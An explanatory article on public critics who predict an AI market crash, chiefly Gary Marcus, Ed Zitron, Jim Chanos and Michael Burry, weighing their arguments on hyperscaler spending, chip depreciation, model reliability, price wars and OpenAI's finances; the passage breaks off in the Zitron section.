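# Gary Marcus, Ed Zitron and other public critics who predict an AI crash

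## Who predicts an AI crash, and what each of them means by it

Since 2023, some writers and investors have argued that the boom in generative AI (software that produces text, images and computer code on request) cannot pay for itself and will end badly. The best known outside finance are Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and hosts a podcast. Jim Chanos and Michael Burry, two investors famous for betting against assets they consider overpriced, have reached similar conclusions from reading company accounts.

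All of them talk about a bubble, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. From here on, "AI bubble" means investment in AI, and share prices built on that investment, far above what future profits will justify. "Crash" means a large and lasting fall in AI share prices, or the failure of major AI companies.

### What the boom costs, and who pays

Most of the money comes from four American companies. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up the capital expenditure they told investors in October 2026 to expect for the year, meaning spending on chips, buildings and power equipment that will be used for several years. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

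Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to its other operations. Other totals are higher because they include more. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports that the data firm FactSet arrived at nearly $800 billion by including finance leases (long rentals that work much like purchases) and customers' prepayments.

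People in the industry call these companies hyperscalers, a name for the largest cloud companies, which rent out computing. The label usually includes Meta, although Meta keeps its computers for its own use. For years the hyperscalers paid for their data centers out of profits from advertising, software, shopping and cloud services. But Fitzgerald found that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and in the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. With less cash of their own, they are borrowing, and the Bank of England said in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. According to IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications*, Goldman Sachs expects about $400 billion in 2027, enough to cover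 over a third of what they build.

### How an AI company makes or loses money

The companies that build the models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), have two big computing bills. The first is for training, which is building a model before anyone uses it. The second is for inference, which is running the finished model to answer users, and it costs money each time. For most of the past decade, the main way to improve models has been scaling, which means using more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Each new generation therefore tended to cost more to train than the last.

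A hypothetical lab has $10 billion of revenue in a year and spends $4 billion serving its customers, mostly on inference. That leaves $6 billion, a gross margin of 60%. It also spends $6 billion on research and training and $3 billion on staff, offices and marketing, so it has an operating loss of $3 billion. A change in the value of securities it issued to investors adds a $2 billion non-cash charge, which brings the net loss to $5 billion. Someone citing the gross margin can therefore say that the lab makes 60 cents on every dollar of revenue, while someone citing the net loss can say that it loses 50 cents, and both are reading the accounts correctly.

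A lab can keep a good gross margin only if it has a moat, a lasting advantage that stops competitors from copying its product and undercutting its price.

The labs own little of the computing they use. They sign compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for capacity in future years, with hyperscalers or neoclouds. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips and often borrow heavily to buy them. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft (Edwards, 2025, *AI won't become a bubble*). The hyperscalers also sign long contracts of this kind. Alphabet, Google's parent, had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its capital spending for the year.

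In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, or lends to it, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. For example, a chipmaker might invest $1 billion in a young AI lab, which then buys $1 billion of the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker now owns part of the lab and reports $1 billion of sales, but it supplied the money for those sales itself. If the lab later finds paying users, the deal was an ordinary investment. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses both its stake and its customer.

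Real deals have this structure. *'Big Short' investor Michael Burry warns Nvidia is the Cisco equivalent* (Rogelberg, 2025) describes how Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, pledged $100 billion to OpenAI in September 2025 and later $10 billion to Anthropic. Anthropic in turn committed $30 billion to running Claude on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's cloud. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replied that the company had not paid anything out yet and that the sums were a "tiny percentage" of its revenue. Nvidia also told analysts that its customers typically pay within 53 days, according to iTiger's *NVIDIA Denies "Vendor Financing" Claims, But Short Sellers Remain Skeptical*, whereas a supplier that lends to its buyers can wait years for payment.

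The 53-day figure is a decent answer to the accusation that Nvidia lends customers the money to buy its chips. It's a weaker answer to the accusation about investments, since a lab can pay promptly with money Nvidia gave it. On whether the investments are "tiny", *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) puts Nvidia's sales at $96 billion in a single quarter by the summer of 2026. The OpenAI pledge as first announced equals about three months of sales at that rate, so most of Nvidia's revenue plainly comes from elsewhere.

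### Marcus and Zitron

Gary Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University who spent the first 25 years of his career as a cognitive scientist. He has founded two AI companies. One of them, Geometric Intelligence, started in 2014 and was bought by Uber two years later (Lichtenberg, 2025, *'It's almost tragic'*). Well before the boom, he argued in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, was a ladder that would not reach the moon, and he returned to the theme in his 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. Since 2023 he has also warned about the industry's finances, mostly in his Substack newsletter. He expects unreliable models and price wars to keep profits thin.

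Ed Zitron owns a small public relations firm, EZPR, and writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, which had more than 80,000 subscribers when *Wired* profiled him in 2025. His weekly podcast, *Better Offline*, has reached Spotify's top 20 technology shows. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) includes extracts from the profile that give both figures. Zitron says his view changed in June 2024, when he read that OpenAI could lose $5 billion that year. He told a Carnegie Endowment interviewer that the more he looked into other companies, the more losses he saw.

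Zitron's public relations firm has mostly technology companies as clients, including some in AI. In recommending *Wired*'s profile of him, Longreads called this an obvious contradiction that Zitron doesn't hide but rarely discusses. When the profile's writer asked whether his attacks on the AI industry had lost him business, he said no. That answer doesn't resolve the contradiction or show whether his calculations are right.

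### Four predictions that get run together

"AI is going to crash" can stand for at least four claims, and each could come true without the other three.

1. *The technology stalls.* Scaling stops producing better models. This need not hurt profits, and might even help them for a while: a lab that gives up on training new models saves one of its largest costs and can go on selling the ones it has.
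2. *AI companies cannot make money.* Models could improve every month and this could still happen, if rivals match each advance and push the price down towards the cost of inference. Users would do very well out of it.
3. *One failure spreads to suppliers.* A lab commits to more computing than it can pay for and goes under, and a neocloud that borrowed on the strength of the contract goes with it. Rival labs might be profitable all the while, and glad to rent the idle chips cheaply.
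4. *Share prices collapse.* All this takes is that buyers paid too much. A company whose profits grow 20% can lose half its market value if its shareholders were counting on 60%.

The dot-com bust is the usual illustration. In the late 1990s investors bid up anything connected with the internet, including Cisco, which made the equipment that carries internet traffic. By Rogelberg's account, Cisco's shares rose 3,800% between 1995 and 2000, making it the most valuable company in the world at about $560 billion. The shares then fell by more than 80%. Cisco stayed profitable after the crash, as *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter* points out, but people who had bought at the top waited nearly 24 years for the shares to return to that price. Meanwhile, the number of people online rose every year. Some people in 1999 said both that the internet was a fad, which was wrong, and that internet shares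 were absurdly expensive, which was right.

Some people who expect a crash also think highly of the technology. Lichtenberg cites John Thornhill of the *Financial Times*, who told readers to brace for a crash and prepare for a "golden age" of AI afterwards. Thornhill was drawing on the economic historian Carlota Perez, who found that earlier technological revolutions went through frenzied investment, then a bust, then lasting value.

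Evidence against one critic's prediction may not count against another's. A model that proves a hard theorem is evidence against the claim that the technology had stalled, but it does very little to weaken the investors' sort of argument, which is about matters such as what Oracle earns on its data centers.

### Chanos: the return on the next dollar

Jim Chanos is a short-seller, which means he borrows shares, sells them, and profits if he can buy them back for less. In June 2025, he compared the leading AI companies with Cisco and Lucent, the network suppliers of the 1990s, and warned that the business would shrink if corporate customers pulled back (Fortune, 2025).

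He made a more exact argument on the RiskReversal podcast, where he said that the hyperscalers' return on each extra dollar invested peaked in 2024 and will fall below their cost of capital by mid-2027. The cost of capital is the return that lenders and shareholders together require. If they require 10% a year, $100 billion of new data centers has to bring in $10 billion a year after costs. If it brings in $8.5 billion, the company can still report a profit, because accounts don't count what shareholders could have earned elsewhere as an expense, but shareholders would have been better off if the company had returned the money.

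The 8.5% is Chanos's own figure for Oracle, a software company that has become a large builder of AI data centers, and he puts it below Oracle's cost of capital, according to The Acquirer's Multiple's *The Magic Is Going To Come From What The Chips Produce Ultimately*. He adds that Oracle will have "fundamental financial problems" if serious AI revenue arrives in 2030 rather than 2027 or 2028. He also worries about the customers because, he says, loss-making companies account for a larger share of the spending now than they did in the telecom boom. He thinks that is fine only while they can keep raising money.

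The measure makes any company that builds quickly look bad. A half-finished data center counts as money invested but earns nothing yet, so the return on new investment dips during a build-out even if the project later becomes very profitable. Chanos's forecast has to refer to more than that dip, and its mid-2027 date has not arrived yet.

The companies have talked about demand but have not answered him on the rate of return. Amazon told analysts in October 2026 that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and that "We can fund this plan." *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. But a company can have more customers than it can serve and still charge them too little. Meta came closer to answering him. It conceded that Muse, its AI model, takes a lot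 of computing to run, and said it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable once the revenue is there.

Microsoft's leaders attach conditions to their optimism about AI. Brad Smith, its president, told Edwards that AI won't become a bubble so long as everyone stays "thoughtful and disciplined". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* that Satya Nadella, its chief executive, would not call AI a bubble in July 2026, but said that it has to lift GDP or things will end badly.

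### Burry: how long a chip lasts

Michael Burry became known for betting against the American housing market before 2008, as told in the book and film *The Big Short*. In November 2025, filings showed that his fund held put options, which pay off when a share price falls, on more than $1 billion of shares in Nvidia and the software company Palantir. He then closed the fund to outside money and started a newsletter. In its first essay, he described Nvidia as the new Cisco, a prediction about both share prices and overbuilding. Burry (2026) held to that view the following March in *Foundations*.

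His other argument is about depreciation, the accounting practice of spreading a machine's cost over the years it is expected to last. Suppose a cloud company buys $30 billion of chips that bring in $12 billion a year before depreciation. If it spreads the cost over six years, it deducts $5 billion a year and reports a yearly profit of $7 billion. If it spreads the cost over three years, it deducts $10 billion a year and reports a profit of $2 billion, with the same cash in the bank. If it chose six years and the chips are no longer useful after three, it has to write off the remaining $15 billion as a loss.

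The effect is strongest while spending is rising. If a company bought $30 billion of chips every year, its depreciation in the third year would be $15 billion lower on the six-year schedule than on the three-year one, but by the sixth year the two charges would be equal. The boost to reported profit lasts only if purchases grow every year, as they have lately.

Burry called this stretching of useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated, as Duprey reports, that it would understate the industry's depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He reasons that Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, so each one loses its economic value long before it stops working. "Fraud" is a strong word for an assumption that the companies publish. Alphabet tells investors that its servers generally have useful lives of six years. Microsoft lengthened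 its estimate from four years to six in 2022. But Amazon shortened its estimate from six years to five for some equipment in 2025, which reduced that year's operating profit by about $700 million, so at least one hyperscaler has found some merit in the concern.

Nvidia replied with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia is so spooked by Google's sudden AI comeback*). Nvidia said that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips stay useful that long, and that its A100, a chip from 2020, was still running at high utilization, as The American Bazaar reported. Burry said that he stood by his analysis. Nadella sided with Nvidia in November 2026, saying that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. But according to eWeek's *Satya Nadella Debates the Future of Microsoft (and AI)*, he had earlier defended Microsoft's pause in building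 data centers partly as a way to avoid getting stuck with old hardware, which sounds closer to Burry's view.

The best evidence so far against Burry's estimate that AI chips last two or three years comes from the rental market. Carmen Li, whose firm Silicon Data tracks hourly rents for AI chips, said in autumn 2026 that rents for some older chips had risen as new ones arrived. Five-year-old chips in heavy use at rising rents are hard to reconcile with Burry's estimate.

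But these are rents during a shortage, and Nvidia expects supply to stay tight at least until its 2028 fiscal year ends. Duprey notes that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for the older ones. The accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, adds that a chip's hourly rent is different from its price, because a buyer pays for all the rent it will still earn. He also separates two questions that people in this dispute tend to merge, whether companies spread the chips' cost over too many years and whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. Chanos could be right about the second question even if Burry is wrong about the first.

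## Gary Marcus: unreliable models, price wars and thin profits

Chanos and Burry start with company accounts, while Marcus draws his conclusions about profits from a technical fault in the models. He argues that this fault limits what customers will pay, and that competition takes most of the remaining profit.

Marcus made the first version of the argument in *What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?* in August 2023. Valuations at the time assumed markets worth trillions of dollars, while the industry's revenue was rumored to be in the hundreds of millions. Most of that revenue came from people writing code or text. Marcus expected programmers to keep using the models because they can find and fix the mistakes. He expected other customers to become disillusioned, like the lawyer who used ChatGPT for legal research and then had to promise a judge not to do so again unsupervised. Search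 was the only use he thought was big enough to matter, but he saw no reason to expect a quick fix there for hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things as fact.

His next article, *What exactly are the economics of AI?*, is more tentative. Marcus wrote that programmers would "never go back", that Microsoft was unlikely to let OpenAI fail, and that models would probably get cheaper to run. But he also wrote that competitors could copy most of the technology, so it wasn't clear that any company had a lasting advantage, and that nobody could predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, which made it hard to build products with one.

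With his later posts added, the argument has five steps:

1. Language models have no world model, meaning an internal picture of the things in a situation and how they behave, which a system can update and consult. A chess program keeps track of the board. A model that has only learned which words tend to follow which may propose an illegal move.
2. Without world models, they stay unreliable.
3. Businesses pay little for work they can't rely on. As Marcus put it, "without reliability, profits are limited."
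4. Every lab uses similar methods and similar data, so none has a moat.
5. Price wars follow, training costs go on rising, and profits stay thin.

Chip suppliers would then suffer too because, as Marcus wrote in *Game over, man?* (2026), nobody can sell chips forever to companies that don't profit from them.

In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus dates steps 4 and 5 to that second article of August 2023. The article mentions the missing moat, but it doesn't mention price wars or predict that OpenAI would lose its lead. The full prediction came a little later, though still early enough to deserve credit. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese-language *Has OpenAI's "WeWork moment" come?*, dates a list that includes no moat, thin profits and price wars to more than two years before June 2026.

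### How much unreliability matters

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, publishes what it calls a hallucination rate. This is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm gave GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, a rate of 59%. A few weeks earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4%.

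Suppose both models can correctly answer 60 questions out of 100. On the other 40, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and the second gives one or two. The rate doesn't measure how many questions a model can answer correctly, and a model that declined every question would score a perfect zero. Still, Marcus says these faults come from the design of language models, and such a wide gap between two models of broadly the same design suggests that training has a lot to do with them. He can fairly reply that one of the strongest models on sale still gives wrong answers to more than half the questions it can't answer correctly, three years after he said nobody was about to fix this.

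The same year's results in mathematics look like they come from a different technology. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. That month Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years.

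A model can produce these results despite frequent mistakes, as long as there is a way to catch them, and mathematics and software have unusually good ways of doing that. Suppose a person can do a task for $100, while a model attempts it for $1 and succeeds 60% of the time. If checking an attempt costs $5 and catches every error, a correct result costs $6 divided by 0.6, or $10, and the company saves 90%. If checking costs $80, because somebody has to redo most of the research, a correct result costs $81 divided by 0.6, or $135, and the company would do better without the model. Making the model free would barely reduce that cost, but raising its success rate to 95% would reduce it to about $85.

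So step 3 seems right for work that is hard to check but wrong for work that is easy to check. Marcus partly acknowledged this in 2023, when he exempted programmers. But he underrated how much money programming could bring in, writing then that coding and mediocre marketing copy were not "remotely enough" to support the valuations. Even within software, results vary by task. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents (models that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves) completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

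### The failures that later models fixed

Marcus has often supported steps 1 and 2 with lists of questions that a current model gets wrong, and his critics have often responded by trying the same questions on the next model. Benjamin Todd did this in *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025). Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of every American state with its population, area and median household income, and GPT-4o left out several states. Todd put the same questions to o1, a newer OpenAI model included in a $20 monthly subscription. It listed all 50 states and made none of the mistakes that Marcus had found. Todd also recalled an earlier list of 15 problems that GPT-3 had failed to solve. Marcus had concluded from them that more data would not produce "trustworthy intelligence".

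An example like the missing states shows only what one model can't do in one month. The economic argument holds only if models stay unreliable for as long as investors are waiting for their money. Marcus has been wary of claiming that much. The blogger Scott Alexander criticized his views on scaling in 2022, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228* reported Marcus's complaint that the critique portrayed him as treating GPT's performance as proof about its whole paradigm. The milder claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't imply a lasting limit on profits.

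In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (December 2024), Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter *Platformer*, argued more broadly that people who dismiss AI as fake and useless stop noticing how fast it improves, and so miss its dangers too. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus conceded that some of this was "dead-on" but complained that Newton had turned him into a stereotype. His posts support this complaint, since he never said that the technology was useless and wrote in *GenAI's day of reckoning may have come* (2025) that it would never disappear.

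But a forecast in the same post, that hallucinations would make agents a disappointment, fits Newton's charge rather well. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that in McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from large organizations were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year before. At smaller organizations the share stayed at 22%.

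Marcus's more interesting reply to the charge that he missed the progress is that it came from his side of the field. He has long favored neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks that learn patterns from data with symbolic systems that follow explicit rules, as a calculator does. He said on the RiskReversal podcast with Chanos that pure scaling had run its course by about 2024, according to Long (2026) in the Chinese-language *"AI Bears" Reflect*. In his view, models have improved since then because labs added code interpreters, which let a model write and run a program instead of guessing the result, and harnesses, which are software that gives a model tools and checks its work. He thinks the labs are reluctant to admit this because it would undermine the story that more money and scale will solve everything. Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, had also argued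 in a 2025 paper that more data centers and chips would bring rapidly diminishing returns, and concluded that the world had reached "peak GenAI". The results of 2026 are hard to fit with that conclusion, whatever produced them.

Marcus may well be right about where much of the improvement came from, but that does little to support his financial argument. A customer who gets a correct answer doesn't care whether a neural network or a Python program produced it, so if symbolic tools are making models reliable, steps 2 and 3 weaken. His explanation also complicates his prediction about who will profit. In the 2025 post, he guessed that language models might end up as a $30–40 billion industry, while a different and perhaps neurosymbolic kind of AI could be a trillion-dollar market. In June 2026 he still thought that some reliable and efficient form of AI might be worth all the data centers,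 and that betting on the present version was premature. If a language model with a code interpreter already counts as a step towards neurosymbolic AI, then the companies taking that step are the ones he expects to earn little. He could answer that these are partial fixes and that fully neurosymbolic AI needs a new design, but then the recent gains do little to vindicate him.

### What customers get back

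Marcus now points to studies of business returns as evidence for step 3. One of them, a famous 2025 MIT report, found that 95% of corporate generative AI pilots had produced no measurable return, but it is now out of date because those pilots used much weaker models than today's.

McKinsey's latest survey of 1,719 professionals and business leaders is a better test. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly use AI in at least one part of the business, and 80% said it had made them personally more productive. Only 37% said it was having a meaningful effect on operating profit. Fortune calls that share unchanged from a year earlier, although McKinsey's previous report put it at 39% (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). By either account, the share didn't rise in a year when the models improved enormously.

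This supports Marcus more than his critics usually admit, but it isn't quite the evidence he needs. Respondents were estimating the effect, and few companies can isolate it. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply and competition forces them all to cut premiums, no insurer's profit rises, yet none can afford to cancel the subscription. An AI company needs its customers to keep paying, and they may do so for a long time without seeing a gain in their accounts.

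Some of them seem to be losing patience. Zhang reports that an Uber executive said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget early in the year, and that the head of another company found it hard to connect faster coding with new features for customers. Labs charge by the token, which is a fragment of a word, and people in Silicon Valley called the habit behind such bills "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible in the hope that output would follow. Ma (2026) reports in *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* that Microsoft moved its Copilot Cowork agent to usage-based pricing because some people ran hundreds of tasks a week. A Microsoft executive called those users "way productive" and said the costs could be very high.

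### Airlines, and a price that falls 13-fold a year

The evidence for step 4 is good. Marcus asked in an earlier post how OpenAI could ever become profitable while Meta was giving away similar technology, and Chinese labs have since taken Meta's place. In *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?* (2026), he says that their open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, forced the price wars. Ma notes that Microsoft was considering offering DeepSeek, one of these models, inside its own product. Epoch AI, a research group, reports in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. It concludes that a lab would struggle to keep an advantage with any fixed level of ability, and has to build better models or offer better services around them.

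In June 2026, in the *Financial Times*, Marcus compared the business to airlines, which have small margins, intense competition and high expenses, and depend on outside vendors for equipment. Ma's headline applies the comparison to hyperscalers, but Marcus was talking about language models in the passage Ma quotes, and the comparison fits the labs better. Amazon can rent its computers to whichever lab wins, and Google designs many of its own AI chips, so it depends less on outside vendors. The comparison does show why AI's popularity may not lead to good returns for investors. Air travel has grown for decades, while airline shareholders have often done badly.

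In the same month, according to Zhang, OpenAI was considering steep cuts to its token prices to win customers from Anthropic. Marcus called this a sign of weakness. He said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI's share offering fell through, as happened with the office-rental company WeWork. He named Anthropic as the likely winner but couldn't say whether it would withstand competition from Google.

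On the podcast, Marcus said that token prices had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in two or three years. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That is 169-fold in two years and about 2,200-fold in three, so the low end of his range is reasonable. Estimates vary a lot with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only about 3-fold on another.

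Suppose a lab sells a billion answers a year at 13 cents each, for revenue of $130 million, and spends 6.5 cents on computing for each one. A year later, the same answer sells for 1 cent, so sales have to grow more than 13-fold for revenue to rise. But the fall in price partly reflects smaller models, better software and better chips, which also cut the lab's costs. If an answer now costs half a cent to serve, the lab's gross profit on 13 billion answers is $65 million, the same as before. If the cost has fallen only to 0.9 cents, and the lab charges 1 cent because a rival is selling nearly at cost, its gross profit is $13 million. Sales have to grow by the same amount in both cases, but profit depends on whether prices fall faster than costs, which Epoch AI's estimate doesn't settle.

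Most customers move to newer models that do more and cost more, so a lab's revenue per customer can rise even as the price of any given level of ability falls sharply.

The rising cost of training may be the strongest part of Marcus's case. He cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop. To recover that much, a new family would have to bring in about $830 million a month in extra gross profit if it stayed ahead of cheap imitations for a year, or more than $3 billion a month if it stayed ahead for three months. Marcus told the podcast that no lab now holds a lead for more than two weeks, which would make recovering the cost impossible. But customers don't all leave in the week that a rival tops a benchmark. They have built their tools and habits around one model, and many will wait for its next version. Expensive training also keeps most would-be competitors from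 developing leading models, which ought to help the few labs that can afford it, unless followers can copy their models for much less.

In November 2026 Marcus wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave had never been demonstrably profitable, except for one Anthropic quarter that he attributed to tokenmaxxing and heavy subsidies from Elon Musk. But the business has grown beyond what he imagined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. That annual rate matches the top of the range Marcus gave in 2025 for the size of the whole industry. In 2023 he doubted that OpenAI could live up to a $29 billion valuation. Investors valued it at half a trillion dollars by the time he discussed the bubble with the Centre for Media,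 Technology and Democracy in *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* Marcus admits that he didn't expect such valuations to last this long.

### Grading 2,218 of his claims

A user of the code-sharing site GitHub called davegoldblatt has tried to score Marcus's whole record in a repository named marcus-claims-dataset. The user had AI models extract every testable claim from the 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022, then judge each of the 2,218 claims against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (2026) reports that Marcus is right more often than wrong on claims that can be checked, and does best when he is specific and technical.

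davegoldblatt gave some of the grading results in a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage. Marcus's 120 claims about hallucination were graded as 57% supported, and his 63 claims about a bubble were graded as 41% contradicted. His claims about security weaknesses also did well. His worst-performing technical claim was that deep learning was hitting a wall, and he made it more often as the evidence against it grew.

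Claude did the main scoring from its own judgment and stored its verdicts without reasons or sources. As a cross-check, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared them with documents from AI companies, which are not neutral about Marcus. The two models agreed on the clearest groups, including security and the bubble, and disagreed on marginal cases. No human verified the results, and the method is somewhat circular because it uses language models to judge Marcus's claim that language models are unreliable. When a commenter asked how Claude had decided that Tesla's product names might cause deaths, davegoldblatt conceded that the dataset offered no evidence beyond Claude's verdict and called it "closer to a structured first draft".

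The total would be hard to interpret even if every claim were graded correctly. Another commenter found trivial statements among the supported claims, such as one that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. A prolific writer can raise his average with such remarks. A bubble claim without a date also can't be fully disproved, though it looks weaker each year that prices hold up, so the verdicts of March 2026 were provisional.

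A third commenter suggested grading chains of claims, so that a true statement would count for less when Marcus used it to support a false one. That would be a much better way to assess his argument, because the dataset can mark "models hallucinate" as supported and "the bubble will burst" as contradicted, but it doesn't record how the first is supposed to lead to the second.

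## Ed Zitron: OpenAI's losses and the companies that depend on it

Ed Zitron's argument is harsher than that of Marcus, who expects competition to take most of the AI companies' profits. Zitron has said since 2024 that OpenAI sells its models for less than they cost to run, so new customers only add to its losses. He thinks OpenAI will fail when investors stop giving it money, and that it will drag down the companies that borrowed to build data centers for it.

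The journalist Garrison Lovely collected some of Zitron's plainest statements of this claim in *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* (Obsolete, June 2026). In September 2025, Zitron wrote that the cost of computing for an average user "vastly exceeds" what the company earns from that user. In November, he told a podcast that inference alone cost OpenAI two or three times its revenue.

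Zitron thinks flat-rate subscriptions hide the problem. He found people on OpenAI's $200-a-month plan who used $1,000 to $2,000 worth of tokens in a week with Codex, its coding tool. Those tokens presumably cost OpenAI less than their list price, but even at half that price it would have lost thousands of dollars a month on each of these people. Microsoft had a similar problem with GitHub Copilot. Customers paying $39 a month could use thousands of dollars' worth of tokens, and Microsoft switched them to paying by the token.

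OpenAI needs a lot of outside money. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation in which the company projected that it would pay out $278 billion more in cash than it took in between 2026 and 2030. It planned to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure over the same years. OpenAI's partners finance much of the construction, so its cash flow doesn't include all the money that others have risked on it.

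### How a failure would spread

Zitron first described the chain of damage in April 2025 and updated it with new figures in *The AI Industry Is Losing* in June 2026.

Oracle has the most to lose. OpenAI has promised to buy $300 billion of computing from it, and Oracle is borrowing to build the data centers. By the end of May 2026, Oracle had $129.5 billion of debt, and its free cash flow for the year was minus $23.7 billion. It had also signed $260 billion of leases that hadn't started yet, and it would owe the rent whether or not OpenAI paid its bills.

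In November, Oracle told its doubters that it had all the money it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract and expected positive free cash flow from the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, as Dina (2026) reports in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. So Oracle can probably finish the buildings. Zitron worries about what happens afterwards if OpenAI can't pay, and raising more debt to finish the buildings would make a default more damaging to Oracle.

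According to Zitron, the neocloud CoreWeave gets 65% of its revenue from Nvidia and from Microsoft, which rents the capacity for OpenAI. Some of the rest comes from OpenAI directly and from Google, which also rents capacity for OpenAI. But Microsoft and Google would presumably still owe CoreWeave the money if OpenAI failed, so much of the danger would come later, if those contracts ran out and nobody renewed them.

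SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, is exposed to OpenAI through the $64 billion it has invested, which it raised partly by borrowing and by selling shares in other companies. Zitron notes that SoftBank failed to get a $6 billion loan against its entire OpenAI stake, which was worth more than $100 billion on paper. Lenders who turned down collateral worth sixteen times the loan must have seriously doubted that they could sell it.

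Microsoft is much safer. OpenAI spent $17.2 billion with it in 2025, less than 6% of Microsoft's revenue of $305 billion. Losing that revenue would hurt Microsoft's cloud business and might leave it with expensive data centers, but it wouldn't threaten the company.

Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company in the chain. Zitron puts OpenAI's computing bill for 2026 at $50 billion, while the four biggest spenders planned to invest more than $700 billion. An OpenAI failure would therefore do its worst damage to Nvidia by frightening the hyperscalers into cutting their own orders. Zitron quotes a June 2026 warning from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, that many borrowers in the supply chain could struggle to pay their debts if hyperscalers slowed their spending. That supports the later steps in his argument, although the bank didn't tie such a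 slowdown to OpenAI.

How far the damage spreads depends mostly on why OpenAI fails. If its customers have moved to Anthropic or Google, those companies will want the idle chips, and Oracle may find a new tenant at a tolerable price. If customers have decided AI isn't worth paying for, Oracle won't find one. Zitron expects the second case because he believes almost nobody except OpenAI, Anthropic and the hyperscalers wants computing on this scale.

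### From "peaking" to doubts about revenue

In July 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", and that it couldn't do much more than it already did. In The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* (April 2026), Kelsey Piper compared his 2024 writing with his recent work. She found that his early articles argued on business grounds that companies were telling their shareholders AI had no effect on revenue, and that the labs would run out of money unless the models got much better. She thought this was plausible at the time.

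Then the models got much better and attracted customers. Piper says that Zitron kept his conclusion but changed his reasons, increasingly alleging fraud. He compared OpenAI to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and said he would bet that OpenAI counted free tokens as revenue, though he admitted he had no proof.

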